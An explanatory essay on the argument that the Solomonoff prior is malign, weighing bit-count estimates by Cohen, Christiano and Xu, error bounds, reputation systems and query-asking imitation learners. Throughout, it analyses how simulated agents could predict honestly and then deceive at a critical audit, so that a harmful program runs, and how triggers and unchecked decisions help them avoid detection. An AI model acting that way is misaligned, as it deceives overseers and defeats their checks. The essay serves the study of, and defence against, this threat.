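In 2025, one commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that whoever relies on the prior could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave the simulators without a motive. Another replied that people need a model of their situation before they can decide anything, and that they get this model from the same prior. They would hold a malign hypothesis as one of their beliefs about the world, without recognizing it as malign.

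### Predicting people who use an uncomputable prior

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that agents inside a program can't compute the universal prior, and also doubts that they could predict people who use a computable stand-in for it. To see which forecast would help them, the agents would simulate a world where someone uses the stand-in. The stand-in runs many programs, including the agents' own, so the simulation contains a second copy of the agents' universe, which runs more slowly than the original. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment is far in the agents' past, so they can no longer choose what to send.

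Nostalgebraist allows that the agents might reason ahead instead of simulating every step. That might work for guessing which channel to use, but it is much harder to work out which false prediction they would want at a point in another world's history that their simulation hasn't reached. More generally, if the agents understand the search through all programs well enough to steer it, people could skip the search and ask the agents. So influencing the prior has to take much less knowledge than running it does.

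The commenter who compared the agents to experts advising a government thinks such gaps are common, and gives chess programs as another example. A chess program should consider how its opponent will reply, how the opponent expects it to answer, and so on. It can't follow this chain to the end, but programs that treat the deeper moves as random still play quite well. Another commenter imagines several people who each get different measurements of a pyramid and have to find its volume. If they are all good at geometry, any of them can work out, without simulating anyone's thoughts, who has enough information to succeed.

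Nostalgebraist answers that some approximations fail badly even when they leave out something very small. The boundary layer of air around an aircraft wing takes up almost no space, but engineers who ignore it will miscalculate how the air affects the wing. The agents' approximate predictor would contain agents using a rougher approximation, which would contain agents using an even rougher one, and the errors might grow from level to level. The commenter with the chess example agreed that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem were of this kind, but thought it probably wasn't.

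The universal prior depends on a choice of programming language, but its defenders usually point out that different versions converge as data come in. It is also uncomputable, to which they reply that it has computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge. Two competent civilizations could approximate the same ideal and go on disagreeing, so agents who want to influence one of them would need to know which approximation it uses.

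Some of the later comments discuss reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device, and that answer randomly when any definite answer would be contradictory. One commenter suspects that agents who used such an oracle to plan a message could send only noise. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, any definite prediction of a player's move fails once the opponent knows it, so the only stable prediction is random. The reply was that most situations allow more than noise. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent with the oracle's own answers, the oracle has still narrowed the choice by 99 bits.

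One can also avoid the uncomputable prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a mixture of all programs up to some fixed length that finish within a fixed time, which a large enough computer could run. A strict time limit would exclude universes full of agents, but it would usually exclude full simulations of our own universe too, so the honest hypotheses would also have to be shortcuts. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, says the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. The oracle in his story can conclude that it is in a simulation without computing the universal prior.

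It is still unclear whom the agents would be trying to fool. Nostalgebraist points out that if everyone is inside some program and trying to work out which one, the manipulators also depend on the prior they are spoiling. They would all be better off if nobody manipulated it, and if they reason alike, perhaps nobody will. Xu considers a related outcome in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it and nobody bothers to manipulate it. Either outcome could fail if some civilizations are more naive than the rest. Xu suggests a civilization with so much computing power that it starts making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thinks of the idea. A commenter described the scheme as an attack on such naive users, and nostalgebraist basically agreed that this made sense.

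## What it costs to recognize the moment

Agents who have found a naive user to fool still have to pick the right prediction to falsify. In the engineers' stream, one prediction is critical and about a million are routine. Telling them apart takes information, and a hypothesis usually needs a longer program to include it. How much length this adds to M depends on its trigger, which is whatever in the hypothesis determines when to deviate.

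### A position, a condition or a judgment

The simplest trigger is a fixed position in the data, as in Switch, which predicts twenty 1s and then only 0s. Writing down an arbitrary position in a stream of 2²⁰ observations takes 20 bits. If the number has no size limit set in advance, the program must also mark where the number ends. Hutter gives a bound of roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n bits for that case, or about 28 bits near the end of the stream.

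Suppose we add a 20-bit switch to H and change nothing else. The new hypothesis has about a millionth of H's weight when it reaches the prediction where it deviates. It would need just under a hundredth to make the engineers reject a harmless program, so its switch must be shorter than seven bits. Only 127 bit strings are that short, so switches of that length can pick out at most 127 of the million positions.

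The positions that take the fewest bits to recognize are those with very short descriptions. Hutter shows that after a long run of 1s, the universal prior gives a 0 at position n a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. A break in the pattern is therefore more probable on day 2²⁰ than on a random day nearby. Hutter calls such positions "magic numbers" and thinks this behavior is odd but not absurd, since programmers did expect software to fail on January 1, 2000. The probabilities of all these breaks add up to a finite total, so the prior can give a break a high probability only rarely. If nobody knows when the sequence began, averaging over the possible starting points smooths out these peaks.

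Engineers worried about switches at fixed positions could start the stream at a random point, or avoid making big decisions at round-numbered positions. Neither precaution would help against a trigger that depends on the data.

Such a trigger is a condition the program can test, for example whether the last entry in a log is "audit started". Those two words take 104 bits in eight-bit characters, many more than a fixed position takes. But a hypothesis that predicts the engineers well probably already represents audits somewhere, and pointing to that part of the program could take far fewer bits than spelling out the words.

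Short conditions tend to be met at the wrong time. Specifying a particular 20-bit string to search for takes about as many bits as specifying a fixed position, and in random data of this length the string appears about once by chance. A 10-bit string appears about a thousand times, and the program deviates at the first of them. A condition therefore saves bits only if critical predictions share a feature that is short to describe and rare elsewhere. Unlike a fixed position, such a condition works in any stream with that feature, wherever the critical prediction falls.

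M doesn't store a position or a condition for deviating, because it leaves the timing to its agents. They picked this stream because of the decision it leads up to, so once they know which stream they want, they also know which prediction in it matters. This is why Xu says in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the switch adds no complexity. The agents do need knowledge and computation, because they have to work out the engineers' data up to the decision before they send anything.

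Simulating other universes takes up computers that the agents could use for things they value directly. Xu answers that most of this computation only has to be done once and can serve many targets. The agents need more computation if a decision depends on precise details of history, because a rough simulation would then get the decision wrong.

Christiano takes this last possibility seriously. If exact simulations of history predict much better than rough ones and require far more computation, the universal prior might be benign once conditioned on real data. He doubts that this would protect people who only reason about the prior, since they can't tell whether a simulation is exactly accurate any better than the simulators can. If the agents' simulations lag behind, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* contends, the agents also have to forecast what they can't yet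 simulate.

The computation required affects M's weight through the agents' choices. If only one civilization in 1,000 thinks the computation is worth doing, M loses about ten bits.

### Too early or too late

M loses its weight and changes nothing if it makes a blatantly false prediction at the wrong moment. If it waits too long, the decision it targets passes before it has used that weight.

Suppose M's trigger catches the critical prediction 90% of the time and goes off by mistake at one routine prediction in 10,000. That sounds accurate, but it means about 105 false alarms in a stream of 2²⁰ predictions. Let M deviate at the first alarm, and let the critical prediction be equally likely to fall anywhere. If a is the expected number of false alarms, M's chance of success is

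0.9 × (1 − e⁻ᵃ) ÷ a

where the part after 0.9 is the chance that no false alarm comes first. With 105 expected false alarms, M succeeds 0.9% of the time. With one false alarm per million routine predictions it succeeds 56% of the time, and with one per ten million, 85%.

So the trigger can give a false alarm on at most about one in a million routine predictions, but missing some critical ones matters much less. A trigger that catches only 60% of critical predictions, with one false alarm per ten million routine ones, succeeds 57% of the time, which is about as good as catching 90% with one false alarm per million.

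Agents with judgment can let the first alarm pass if waiting gives them a better chance of success. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the present prediction is the critical one and a 60% chance that it is still to come, and they expect to catch it half the time if it comes. Deviating now succeeds with probability 20%, and waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so they should wait. Late in the stream, the chance that it is still to come might be down to 20%. Waiting then succeeds with probability only 10%, so they should deviate on the same 20% suspicion.

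All this assumes a blatantly false prediction. If the agents only want to block harmless programs, they can shade their forecasts slightly, losing about 0.012 bits each time on average. Shading every prediction in the stream would lose them about 13,000 bits, so they still need a trigger. But 105 false alarms would lose them only a little over one bit. A trigger that is nearly useless for getting a harmful program run may therefore be good enough for stopping a harmless one.

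A malign hypothesis isn't penalized for a false alarm when nobody observes the outcome. In a comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano supposes that malign agents can recognize the important decisions that never produce feedback, and deviate only there. It matters more for these agents to be right about whether there will be feedback than about how high the stakes are.

### Choosing which stream to target

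The agents have to be predicting the right stream before they can time a deviation. Specifying one camera on Earth could take hundreds of bits, and one might expect M to need those bits too.

Christiano argues that the penalty for targeting one prediction doesn't depend on how hard the camera is to describe. The agents search the worlds they simulate for predictions worth influencing, then divide their effort among them. The penalty for targeting any one, in bits, is log₂ of the number of predictions they want to influence. If there are 1,024 and the agents treat them equally, each gets 1/1,024 of M's weight, a penalty of ten bits. Cohen had written this penalty as the bits needed to specify the camera minus the bits saved by the anthropic update. Christiano replied that it is tricky to think about a rather small number as the difference between two giant ones.

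Christiano counts predictions rather than streams, so his count already includes the choice of moment. If the agents plan to deviate at one point in each stream, timing adds nothing to the ten bits. If they can't decide between eight points in the same stream and divide their weight among them, timing adds three bits. A hypothesis with a fixed switch needs bits to specify the stream and then up to 20 more to specify the position.

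Xu guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important, which accounts for about ten of the 30 to 40 bits that the agents gain by ignoring everything else. In exchange, they predict badly where nothing is at stake, which doesn't matter to them. In another discussion of the argument, a commenter supposed that one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, which would make the gain about 50 bits. Nobody in these discussions can measure the fraction, so Xu's ten bits could be off by a lot.

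An objector in that discussion doubted that the agents have any such advantage. They argued that if predicting a stream is very useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give an honest program a short way to find the stream. Someone replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other places on Earth, but no simpler. This seems right about the camera, but not about Cohen's direct version of the anthropic update, which selects for importance itself.

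Xu also argues that M's program has plenty of room for properties that make its agents care about one particular decision. The data before an important decision might contain a megabyte of information, while Xu estimates that specifying a universe with agents in it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes. One reader objected that M competes with the shortest honest explanation of the data, which could be far shorter than the data. Xu answered that the megabyte referred to the length of that explanation. Even so, H has the same megabyte available, so M has room to be specific but isn't necessarily shorter than H.

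Cohen argues that if the agents tried to save bits by choosing fewer targets, they would probably miss us. If they pick 8 of the 1,024 predictions at random, specifying one of the 8 takes three bits instead of ten, but the chance that ours is among them is only 1 in 128. If many civilizations do this and choose differently, about one in 128 of them will target us, and counting only those adds seven bits, which brings the total back to ten.

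Christiano mostly agreed, and restated the point by comparing two ways a program can arrive at a stream. It can pick out an important prediction directly, or a channel that agents control. If the second way has more weight, the agents control every important prediction. If the first has more, they might take over a few, but only a tiny fraction unless the two weights are very close.

Xu suggests that the engineers could make targeting harder by using very precise historical data to choose the programming language that defines the prior. To know which language the engineers will choose, the agents would have to simulate that history exactly. Without that knowledge, the agents would lose the 20 to 30 bits that, on Xu's figures, they gain by concentrating on languages that favor their own universe. The defense fails if exact simulation is easy in some universes, or if civilizations favored by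 different languages can coordinate.

### Cohen's estimates

In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen used numbers to compare a program whose agents make the anthropic update and later deviate with the direct program, which never deviates. Both programs still have to put some of their weight on our particular camera, and Cohen leaves out the resulting penalty because it is the same for both.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate, in bits | Range |
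|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output the anthropic update | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18–100 |

By these estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, which would give it about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight. Cohen presents the estimates as guesses. Each range is a 50% interval for what the estimate would become if Cohen thought about it alone for an hour and wrote up the reasoning.

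Cohen adds that the ranges are fairly correlated. If every entry is at the low end, the program with agents takes 47 bits and the direct program takes 18. If every entry is at the high end, they take 277 and 100. The direct program is shorter in both cases. The program with agents is shorter only if its entries are low while the direct program's entry is high, for instance at 47 bits against 100, and the correlation makes that less likely.

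The five bits for deciding to deviate are a small part of the total. They represent Cohen's guess that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so only to survive. Neither these bits nor any other entry in the table covers recognizing the moment to deviate, so on this point Cohen's accounting matches Xu's.

Christiano objected that the first three entries describe a program that runs one universe, waits for agents, and happens to read the place where they are sending, while the direct program searches many possible worlds for important predictions. For a fair comparison, Christiano said, the first program should also search, looking for whatever pattern agents could most easily make in order to be found. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a version of the direct program without an obviously simpler counterpart of this kind.

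The fourth and fifth entries together imply that only about one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior and then deviates. Christiano called this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible", and questioned why the two entries were separate, since agents who want influence would presumably do both. The search would also avoid most of the fourth entry, because civilizations that aren't interested don't build beacons, and a program that looks for beacons needs no extra bits to exclude them.

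Cohen partly conceded, lowering the estimate for guessing how to control the output from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. This reduces the total from 96 bits to 81 and the gap from 66 to 51. Cohen also accepted that searching for signals would save a significant number of bits compared with the first three entries. Cohen's very preliminary view was that searching for the agents' messages and searching for important data streams are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

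That last concession matters more than the revised estimate. If the search for signals is 10 bits shorter than the 30-bit direct program and avoids the fourth entry, the program with agents takes 20 + 5 = 25 bits, five fewer than the direct program. If the search is 10 bits longer, the program with agents takes 45 bits, 15 more than the direct program. Almost no objection to the details would reverse a gap of 66 bits, but one could reverse a gap this small.

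### A ledger for H and M

The table below is illustrative. H is the direct program, and M searches for agents' signals and lets the agents choose the moment. The last column is for H with a fixed switch added. The 30 and the 5 are Cohen's estimates. The 20 in M's column is based on the assumption that Christiano is right by ten bits about which search is shorter. The figure of 1,024 targets is made up.

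| Entry, in bits | H | M | H with a fixed switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding important streams (H) or agents' signals (M) | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Picking this stream out of 1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents who want to deviate | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Recognizing the moment | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **40** | **35** | **60** |

M is five bits shorter than H, so it has about 97% of the weight if the two predict equally well until the critical prediction. That is enough to make the engineers reject a harmless program, but making them run a harmful one would take a lead of nearly seven bits. The hypothesis with the fixed switch is 20 bits behind H, so it has too little weight to do either.

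If M needed those 20 bits for its timing, it would be 15 bits behind H and just as powerless. The case for M therefore depends on the zero in the fourth row, which neither Cohen nor Christiano disputes. The second row cancels because H has to spread its weight over the same important streams.

The third row could matter more than it seems. If M's search can't avoid Cohen's fourth entry after all, perhaps because it also picks up signals that civilizations sent for other reasons, that adds up to 15 bits. M then falls from five bits ahead to ten behind, too far to block even a harmless program.

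Most of the disagreement is about the first row, the number of bits it takes to find the agents' signals. If it takes 15 bits, M is ten bits ahead of H and can get the harmful program run. If it takes 30, the same as H's search, M is five bits behind but can still block the harmless program. If it takes 40, M is 15 bits behind and can do neither. All three figures are compatible with Cohen's view that the two searches differ by at most 15 bits. Neither Cohen nor Christiano has written either search as a program.

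## What bounds on total error limit, and what they leave open

Nobody has settled whether H or M has the shorter program, but some guarantees about the mixture hold either way. They require only that one hypothesis, here H, is true, meaning that the data follow its probabilities, and that it starts with some positive weight w, however small. These assumptions limit the total error the mixture can ever make, even if every other hypothesis is malign.

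### The majority-vote bound

In the simplest case, every hypothesis predicts each bit with certainty, and the predictor chooses the bit with more weight behind it. A hypothesis loses all its weight the first time it is wrong. If we don't rescale the remaining weights, the total starts at 1 and can only shrink.

Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong bit, and all of that disappears. After k errors, at most 2⁻ᵏ is left. H is never wrong, so its weight w is still there. This means that w ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, or

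k ≤ log₂(1/w)

If H's program is 100 bits long, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the vote makes at most 100 errors, however long the stream runs.

No predictor can do better in general, because some collections of hypotheses force this many errors, as Hutter points out in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. For example, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, one for every possible run of 100 bits. Whatever a predictor guesses, one of them predicts the opposite every time, and if that one is true, the predictor is wrong 100 times in a row.

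### Solomonoff's bound for noisy data

In noisy data even H gets some bits wrong, so Solomonoff's bound, from 1978, compares probabilities instead of counting errors. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that H and the mixture give to a 1, and square it. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the theorem for binary data: the expected total of these squares, over the whole stream, is at most

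½ ln(1/w)

For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this limit is about 35. Hutter proves a version for any number of symbols, with a limit of ln(1/w). That limit is twice as large because this version sums the squared differences for every symbol, and in a binary stream the differences for 0 and 1 are the same size.

Hutter's proof uses relative entropy, which measures how much worse the mixture's logarithmic score is than H's, on average. For one prediction, it is the expected value of

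ln(H's probability for what happens ÷ the mixture's probability for what happens)

Adding these logarithms over the whole stream gives the logarithm of a product. The product of a predictor's step-by-step probabilities is the probability it gave to the entire data, so the total is the expected value of

ln(H's probability for all the data ÷ the mixture's probability for all the data)

The mixture's probability for the data is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least w times H's probability. The ratio of H's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most 1/w, and the total relative entropy is at most ln(1/w). For a yes-or-no prediction, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, which gives Solomonoff's limit of ½ ln(1/w). In bits, the limit on relative entropy is log₂(1/w), which is again 100 for a 100-bit program.

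A limit on total error also limits the number of large errors. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 35 ÷ 0.01, or about 3,500. Hutter also proves a limit on the number of wrong guesses if the predictor always picks the most probable symbol. This limit is looser when the data is noisy. If H itself would guess wrong 10,000 times, the mixture is expected to make at most about 1,740 more wrong guesses than H, compared with at most 139 on data without noise.

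### Following only the heaviest hypothesis

These limits depend on averaging over hypotheses. Many methods instead use only the hypothesis with the most weight, and *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows how much weaker the limits then become.

In one of their examples, N hypotheses have equal weights. H predicts 1s forever and is true. Each of the others works like Switch, predicting 1s up to some position in the stream and 0s from then on, and no two switch at the same position. A predictor that follows one hypothesis at a time may always pick the one about to fail, in which case it is wrong N − 1 times. This is certain if the hypotheses that fail sooner are slightly heavier. A majority vote over the same hypotheses is wrong at most once, because only one hypothesis disagrees with the rest at each step, and one hypothesis can't decide the vote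 until only two are left.

Each error removes a hypothesis with at least as much weight as H. If H has weight w, at most 1/w hypotheses can have that much weight, so the number of errors stays below 1/w. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 10³⁰ errors instead of 100. Poland and Hutter prove a similar limit for noisy data and show that it can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

Poland and Hutter also describe a case where an equally large total error does little harm, and they call it tolerable in practice. H is a fair coin, its rivals are coins with slightly different biases, and the total comes from tiny errors over an enormous number of predictions. In the example with N hypotheses, the errors stay large for about 1/w steps, which they consider critical. They also regard training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as roughly a search for a single best hypothesis.

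Even a predictor that averages can lose the logarithmic limit if its averages are slightly off. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only approximate the mixture. If the total relative entropy between the mixture and the approximation is at most η on data drawn from the mixture, the limit on error gains a term proportional to η/w. In the worst case, this term is unavoidable.

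To prove this, Li and Teng build a predictor that copies the mixture except after one rare beginning of the data, where it makes coin-flip predictions. If the mixture gives that beginning a probability of one in a million, each coin-flip prediction adds at most a millionth of a bit to the total error. The predictor can therefore match the mixture almost perfectly on average and still fail completely in one rare situation. The extra error is only a small multiple of η when averaged over all possible true hypotheses in proportion to their prior weights.

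### What it takes to flip a vote

Deviating hypotheses can flip a majority vote only if they hold at least half of the weight at the same moment. They lose that weight when the true bit comes in, whether or not they win the vote.

Every flipped vote at least doubles H's share of the remaining weight, so if that share is s at any point in the stream, at most log₂(1/s) flips can follow. If H has a tenth of the weight, at most three more votes can be flipped, and if it has more than half, none can.

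To use up all 100 errors, the malign hypotheses would have to split into groups that each deviate at a different prediction, the first group with half the weight, the next with a quarter, and so on. If they all deviate together, they flip only one vote.

The engineers don't go by a simple majority. They run a program only if the mixture gives "harmless" at least 99%. Suppose H is certain about every audit and always right. The mixture's probabilities for the true verdicts, multiplied together, can then never fall below w. Each time the engineers run a harmful program, the mixture gave the true verdict at most 1%, so after k such mistakes

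w ≤ 0.01ᵏ

With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, k is at most 15. They reject a harmless program only when the mixture gives the true verdict less than 99%, and the same limit on total error allows about 6,900 such rejections. The 99% threshold therefore lowers the maximum number of dangerous mistakes from 100 to 15 but allows thousands of wasteful ones. A count of lost votes might include none of these rejections, since "harmless" can be the more probable verdict every time.

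This calculation also holds if M hedges, because it uses only the mixture's probabilities. A stricter threshold would allow fewer harmful programs. But to rule out even the first one in advance, the engineers would have to require a probability above 1 − w, and with w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ they would never run anything.

### One hundred errors in a billion predictions

The majority-vote bound limits the number of errors, but not when they happen or how much harm they do. One hundred errors in a billion predictions is an error rate of one in ten million, which is excellent by most standards, but the rate would be the same if one of those errors caused a catastrophe.

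Suppose an error costs 1 unit on a routine prediction, 1,000 on each of 99 serious ones, and a billion on the critical one. If 100 errors fall at random among the billion predictions, their expected total cost is about 200. If the agents behind the deviations choose where the errors fall, the cost can be

99 × 1,000 + 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,099,000

The worst total harm the bound allows is the sum of the 100 largest stakes. Here, nearly all of that sum comes from a single prediction, so reducing the limit from 100 errors to one would reduce the worst case by less than a hundredth of a percent.

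A large error is also possible late in a long stream. Solomonoff infers from the fixed total that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. Poland and Hutter deny that such a rate follows, because the squared errors don't have to decrease steadily. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* makes a more careful claim for data without noise, which is that one minus the probability that the mixture assigns to the true symbol at time t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of times. This still allows rare large errors at any time.

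### Weighting updates by stakes

The engineers could give important predictions more weight, for example by multiplying each hypothesis's logarithmic score by the stake. A false prediction with a stake of 100 would then lower M's score by a hundred times as many bits as the same prediction with a stake of 1.

This doesn't help against a first deviation. Until then, H and M have equal scores whatever the multipliers are, and the larger penalty comes only after the engineers have acted.

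The multiplier could help against later deviations. With a stake of 100, M would lose 1.6 bits instead of 0.016 each time it shaded a forecast to block a harmless program, so it couldn't keep doing this for dozens of programs. But the multiplier also increases what M gains by luck. In the rare case where such a program turns out to be harmful, M gains about 360 bits instead of 3.6, enough to leave H with almost no weight after one unlucky audit. M's odds against H can then rise by a factor of 1,024 much more often than one time in 1,024.

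The engineers can avoid this by scaling the stakes so that the largest counts as 1 and all others count as less. A small change to Hutter's proof then shows that the total relative entropy, with each prediction weighted by its scaled stake, is at most log₂(1/w) bits. In the original units, the limit is the largest stake times log₂(1/w). For the stream above, that is 100 billion, although the catastrophe itself is a loss of only one billion. Each routine prediction would also count a billionth as much as usual, so the mixture would learn almost nothing from it.

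Stakes could instead affect the weights before any data arrive. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers giving more weight to cases where the predictor's decisions influence a large part of the universe. Agents might build many copies of the predictor's situation, but most would control very little and so would get little weight. However, somebody has to define importance before the predictor has learned anything. If the definition overrates some worthless region of space, the agents can put their copies in charge of it. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the definition right, and reports that Christiano was too.

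### What the bounds assume

All these limits assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the mixture. Poland and Hutter call this assumption essential in general, both for mixtures and for predictors that follow a single hypothesis. Without it, a predictor can be wrong at every step, as in Putnam's construction.

The limit may still be useful if the mixture contains only a close approximation to the truth. If the best honest hypothesis in the mixture scores b bits worse than the truth over the whole stream, the limit on relative entropy rises from log₂(1/w) to log₂(1/w) + b. But a shortfall of just a thousandth of a bit per prediction adds up to a million bits after a billion predictions, which raises a limit of 100 bits to 1,000,100.

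The limits also assume that the true outcomes enter the data. They don't count errors on predictions that nobody checks, so there can be any number of those. Delays in checking also raise the limits. If 50 more programs come up for a decision while the engineers wait for an audit, a group of deviators with most of the weight can flip 51 votes before losing any of that weight. The majority-vote limit then rises from 100 errors to 5,100.

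A count of errors is also less meaningful if an error changes what happens next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) notes that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Earlier formal work on imitation learning assumes that the environment restarts, but this paper studies a learner that never gets a restart and sometimes asks the demonstrator, the person it imitates, what to do. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of a bad event instead of the number of errors.

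### Raters who spend their reputation

Websites that recommend films or products face a similar problem. A rater can give honest ratings until the site trusts them, then use that trust to promote something bad. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose an influence limiter. For each item, the site measures how far a rating moved its prediction toward or away from the opinion the user later gives. On the next item, the rater can do no more harm than the good they have done so far, plus a small allowance c/n. An attacker with n fake accounts can therefore do at most c of net harm.

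If prediction error runs from 0 to 1, a rater who has reduced it by 0.01 on each of 100 films has earned enough influence to make the next prediction completely wrong. Resnick and Sami accept this, limiting net damage rather than damage on any single item, because a fixed cap would waste information from good raters. This seems acceptable for films, where the hundred improvements are worth about as much as the one bad recommendation takes away. But improving a million routine predictions does not compensate for a catastrophe.

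The limiter would restrict M more than the mixture does in one respect. A rater gains influence only by improving on the prediction as it stood just before their rating, so if M always repeats H's earlier prediction, it gains none and keeps only its initial allowance. In the mixture, M keeps its odds just by agreeing with H. But if M goes first under the limiter and H agrees, M gets the credit and H gains no influence.

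The limiter also discards some information from genuine raters while they build up influence. The amount grows with the logarithm of n/c, and Resnick and Sami prove that any equally robust system must discard about as much. If attackers could create unlimited accounts, the site would have to ignore all raters. A mixture can include infinitely many hypotheses only because it gives most of them almost no initial weight.

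Two years before describing the malign prior, Christiano worked on a more general version of the reputation problem. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, imagines a community whose members meet in pairs and decide whether to interact. An interaction gives each of them a payoff between −ρ and ρ, and feedback can be so noisy that a member can't tell a failed favor from a fake one. Christiano gives a protocol under which the honest members do nearly as well as if they had dealt only with each other. Over k interactions per member, each dishonest member adds a loss of at most a constant times

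ρ × k^(2/3)

This bound grows more slowly than k, so the average loss per interaction shrinks toward zero. Christiano also proves that, in the worst case, no protocol can get the loss below a constant times ρ × √k, because the honest members need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones.

Both formulas are proportional to ρ, the largest amount anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. If that amount is a billion in one interaction and at most 1 in each of the others, ρ is a billion. After 1,000 interactions per member, and ignoring the constant, the protocol's guarantee allows a loss of 100 billion per dishonest member. A member who behaves perfectly 999 times and cheats only in the interaction worth a billion causes a loss of at most a billion, a hundredth of what the guarantee allows.

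## The case for asking when hypotheses disagree

Bayes's rule and reputation systems reduce M's influence only after it has done its damage. The engineers could instead compare H's and M's forecasts before acting and, if the two disagree, ask someone who knows the answer. Several researchers have turned this idea into precise rules and proved limits on what can still go wrong.

### Learners that decline to answer

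In the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy divided the problem of malign hypotheses into two tiers. The first is to make sure the correct hypothesis has roughly as much weight as the malign ones. The second is to deal sensibly with uncertainty when both have noticeable weight.

In Kosoy's proposal for the second tier, a system learns a teacher's goals by predicting the teacher's behavior. Most of the time the correct and malign hypotheses predict the same behavior, so the system's predictions are confident. When the hypotheses diverge, its predictions are uncertain, and it could heavily discount those times. It would then learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve over the period where the hypotheses agree.

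Taylor replied that this sounded a lot like KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, from a paper by Li, Littman and Walsh. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it sees the true answer whenever it says "I don't know". Its success is measured by how rarely it has to say so.

Ones and Switch agree on twenty 1s and then disagree. A KWIK learner considering both hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at the twenty-first bit, sees a 1, and drops Switch, having asked one question and made no errors. It can need many more questions in other cases. In Poland and Hutter's example with N hypotheses, a majority vote is wrong at most once, but the KWIK learner has to ask N − 1 times, because it asks whenever even one hypothesis disagrees with the rest.

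Hypotheses that give probabilities nearly always disagree a little, so a rule for when to ask has to specify which hypotheses count and how much disagreement is too much.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner does both. Suppose the demonstrator is an auditor who, given time, can decide "run" or "leave" for any program, and the hypotheses predict that decision. At each step the imitator either decides by itself or queries the auditor, whose decision then stands.

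The imitator updates its weights by Bayes's rule, but only on decisions the auditor made, since its own decisions aren't evidence about the auditor. M therefore loses weight for a false prediction only if the imitator asked the auditor.

Next, the imitator selects a top set of hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every heavier hypothesis, where α is a small number chosen by the designers. Suppose α is 0.001 and M is the only hypothesis heavier than H. Then H stays in the top set as long as M is at most 999 times as heavy. H can be nine bits behind M, but it drops out at ten bits, or 1,024 to 1.

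For each possible decision, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it, and makes that decision with that probability. These minimums add up to 1 only if all the members agree. Whatever is missing becomes the probability of a query:

probability of a query = 1 − (lowest probability of "run" + lowest probability of "leave")

The table below assumes that H and M are both in the top set and uses the forecasts from the earlier examples.

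| Program | H's probability of "run" | M's probability of "run" | Imitator runs it | Imitator leaves it | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Harmful, M wants it run | 5% | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Harmless, M wants it blocked | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Harmless, M shades its forecast | 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

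In every row, the imitator makes a given decision on its own with at most the probability that H gives that decision. M can lower a minimum but can't raise it above H's figure, so M can only turn decisions into queries. M's extra weight doesn't change this, provided H is still in the top set.

Asking leaves some risk that the harmful program runs. If H is right that the auditor would run it 5% of the time, the imitator runs it 5% of the time without asking, and the auditor runs it in 5% of the cases where the imitator asks, for a total of 9.7%. M's disagreement can nearly double the chance of a bad decision, but no more than that. If the auditor would never run the program, the chance stays at zero.

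Shading fails almost completely because the imitator, unlike the engineers, has no threshold that a tiny shift could cross. M's shaded forecast leads the imitator to ask in only about one case in 90.

The imitator also almost never outputs the hedged message in Taylor's example of the sealed room, because H gives that message almost no probability. For every other report, M's probability is half of H's, so the minimums add up to about one half. The imitator therefore gives an ordinary report half the time and asks the rest of the time, but asking means waiting a year for the person to come out.

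### What Cohen and colleagues proved

The theorems assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator.

Theorem 2 says how likely the true hypothesis is to stay in the top set:

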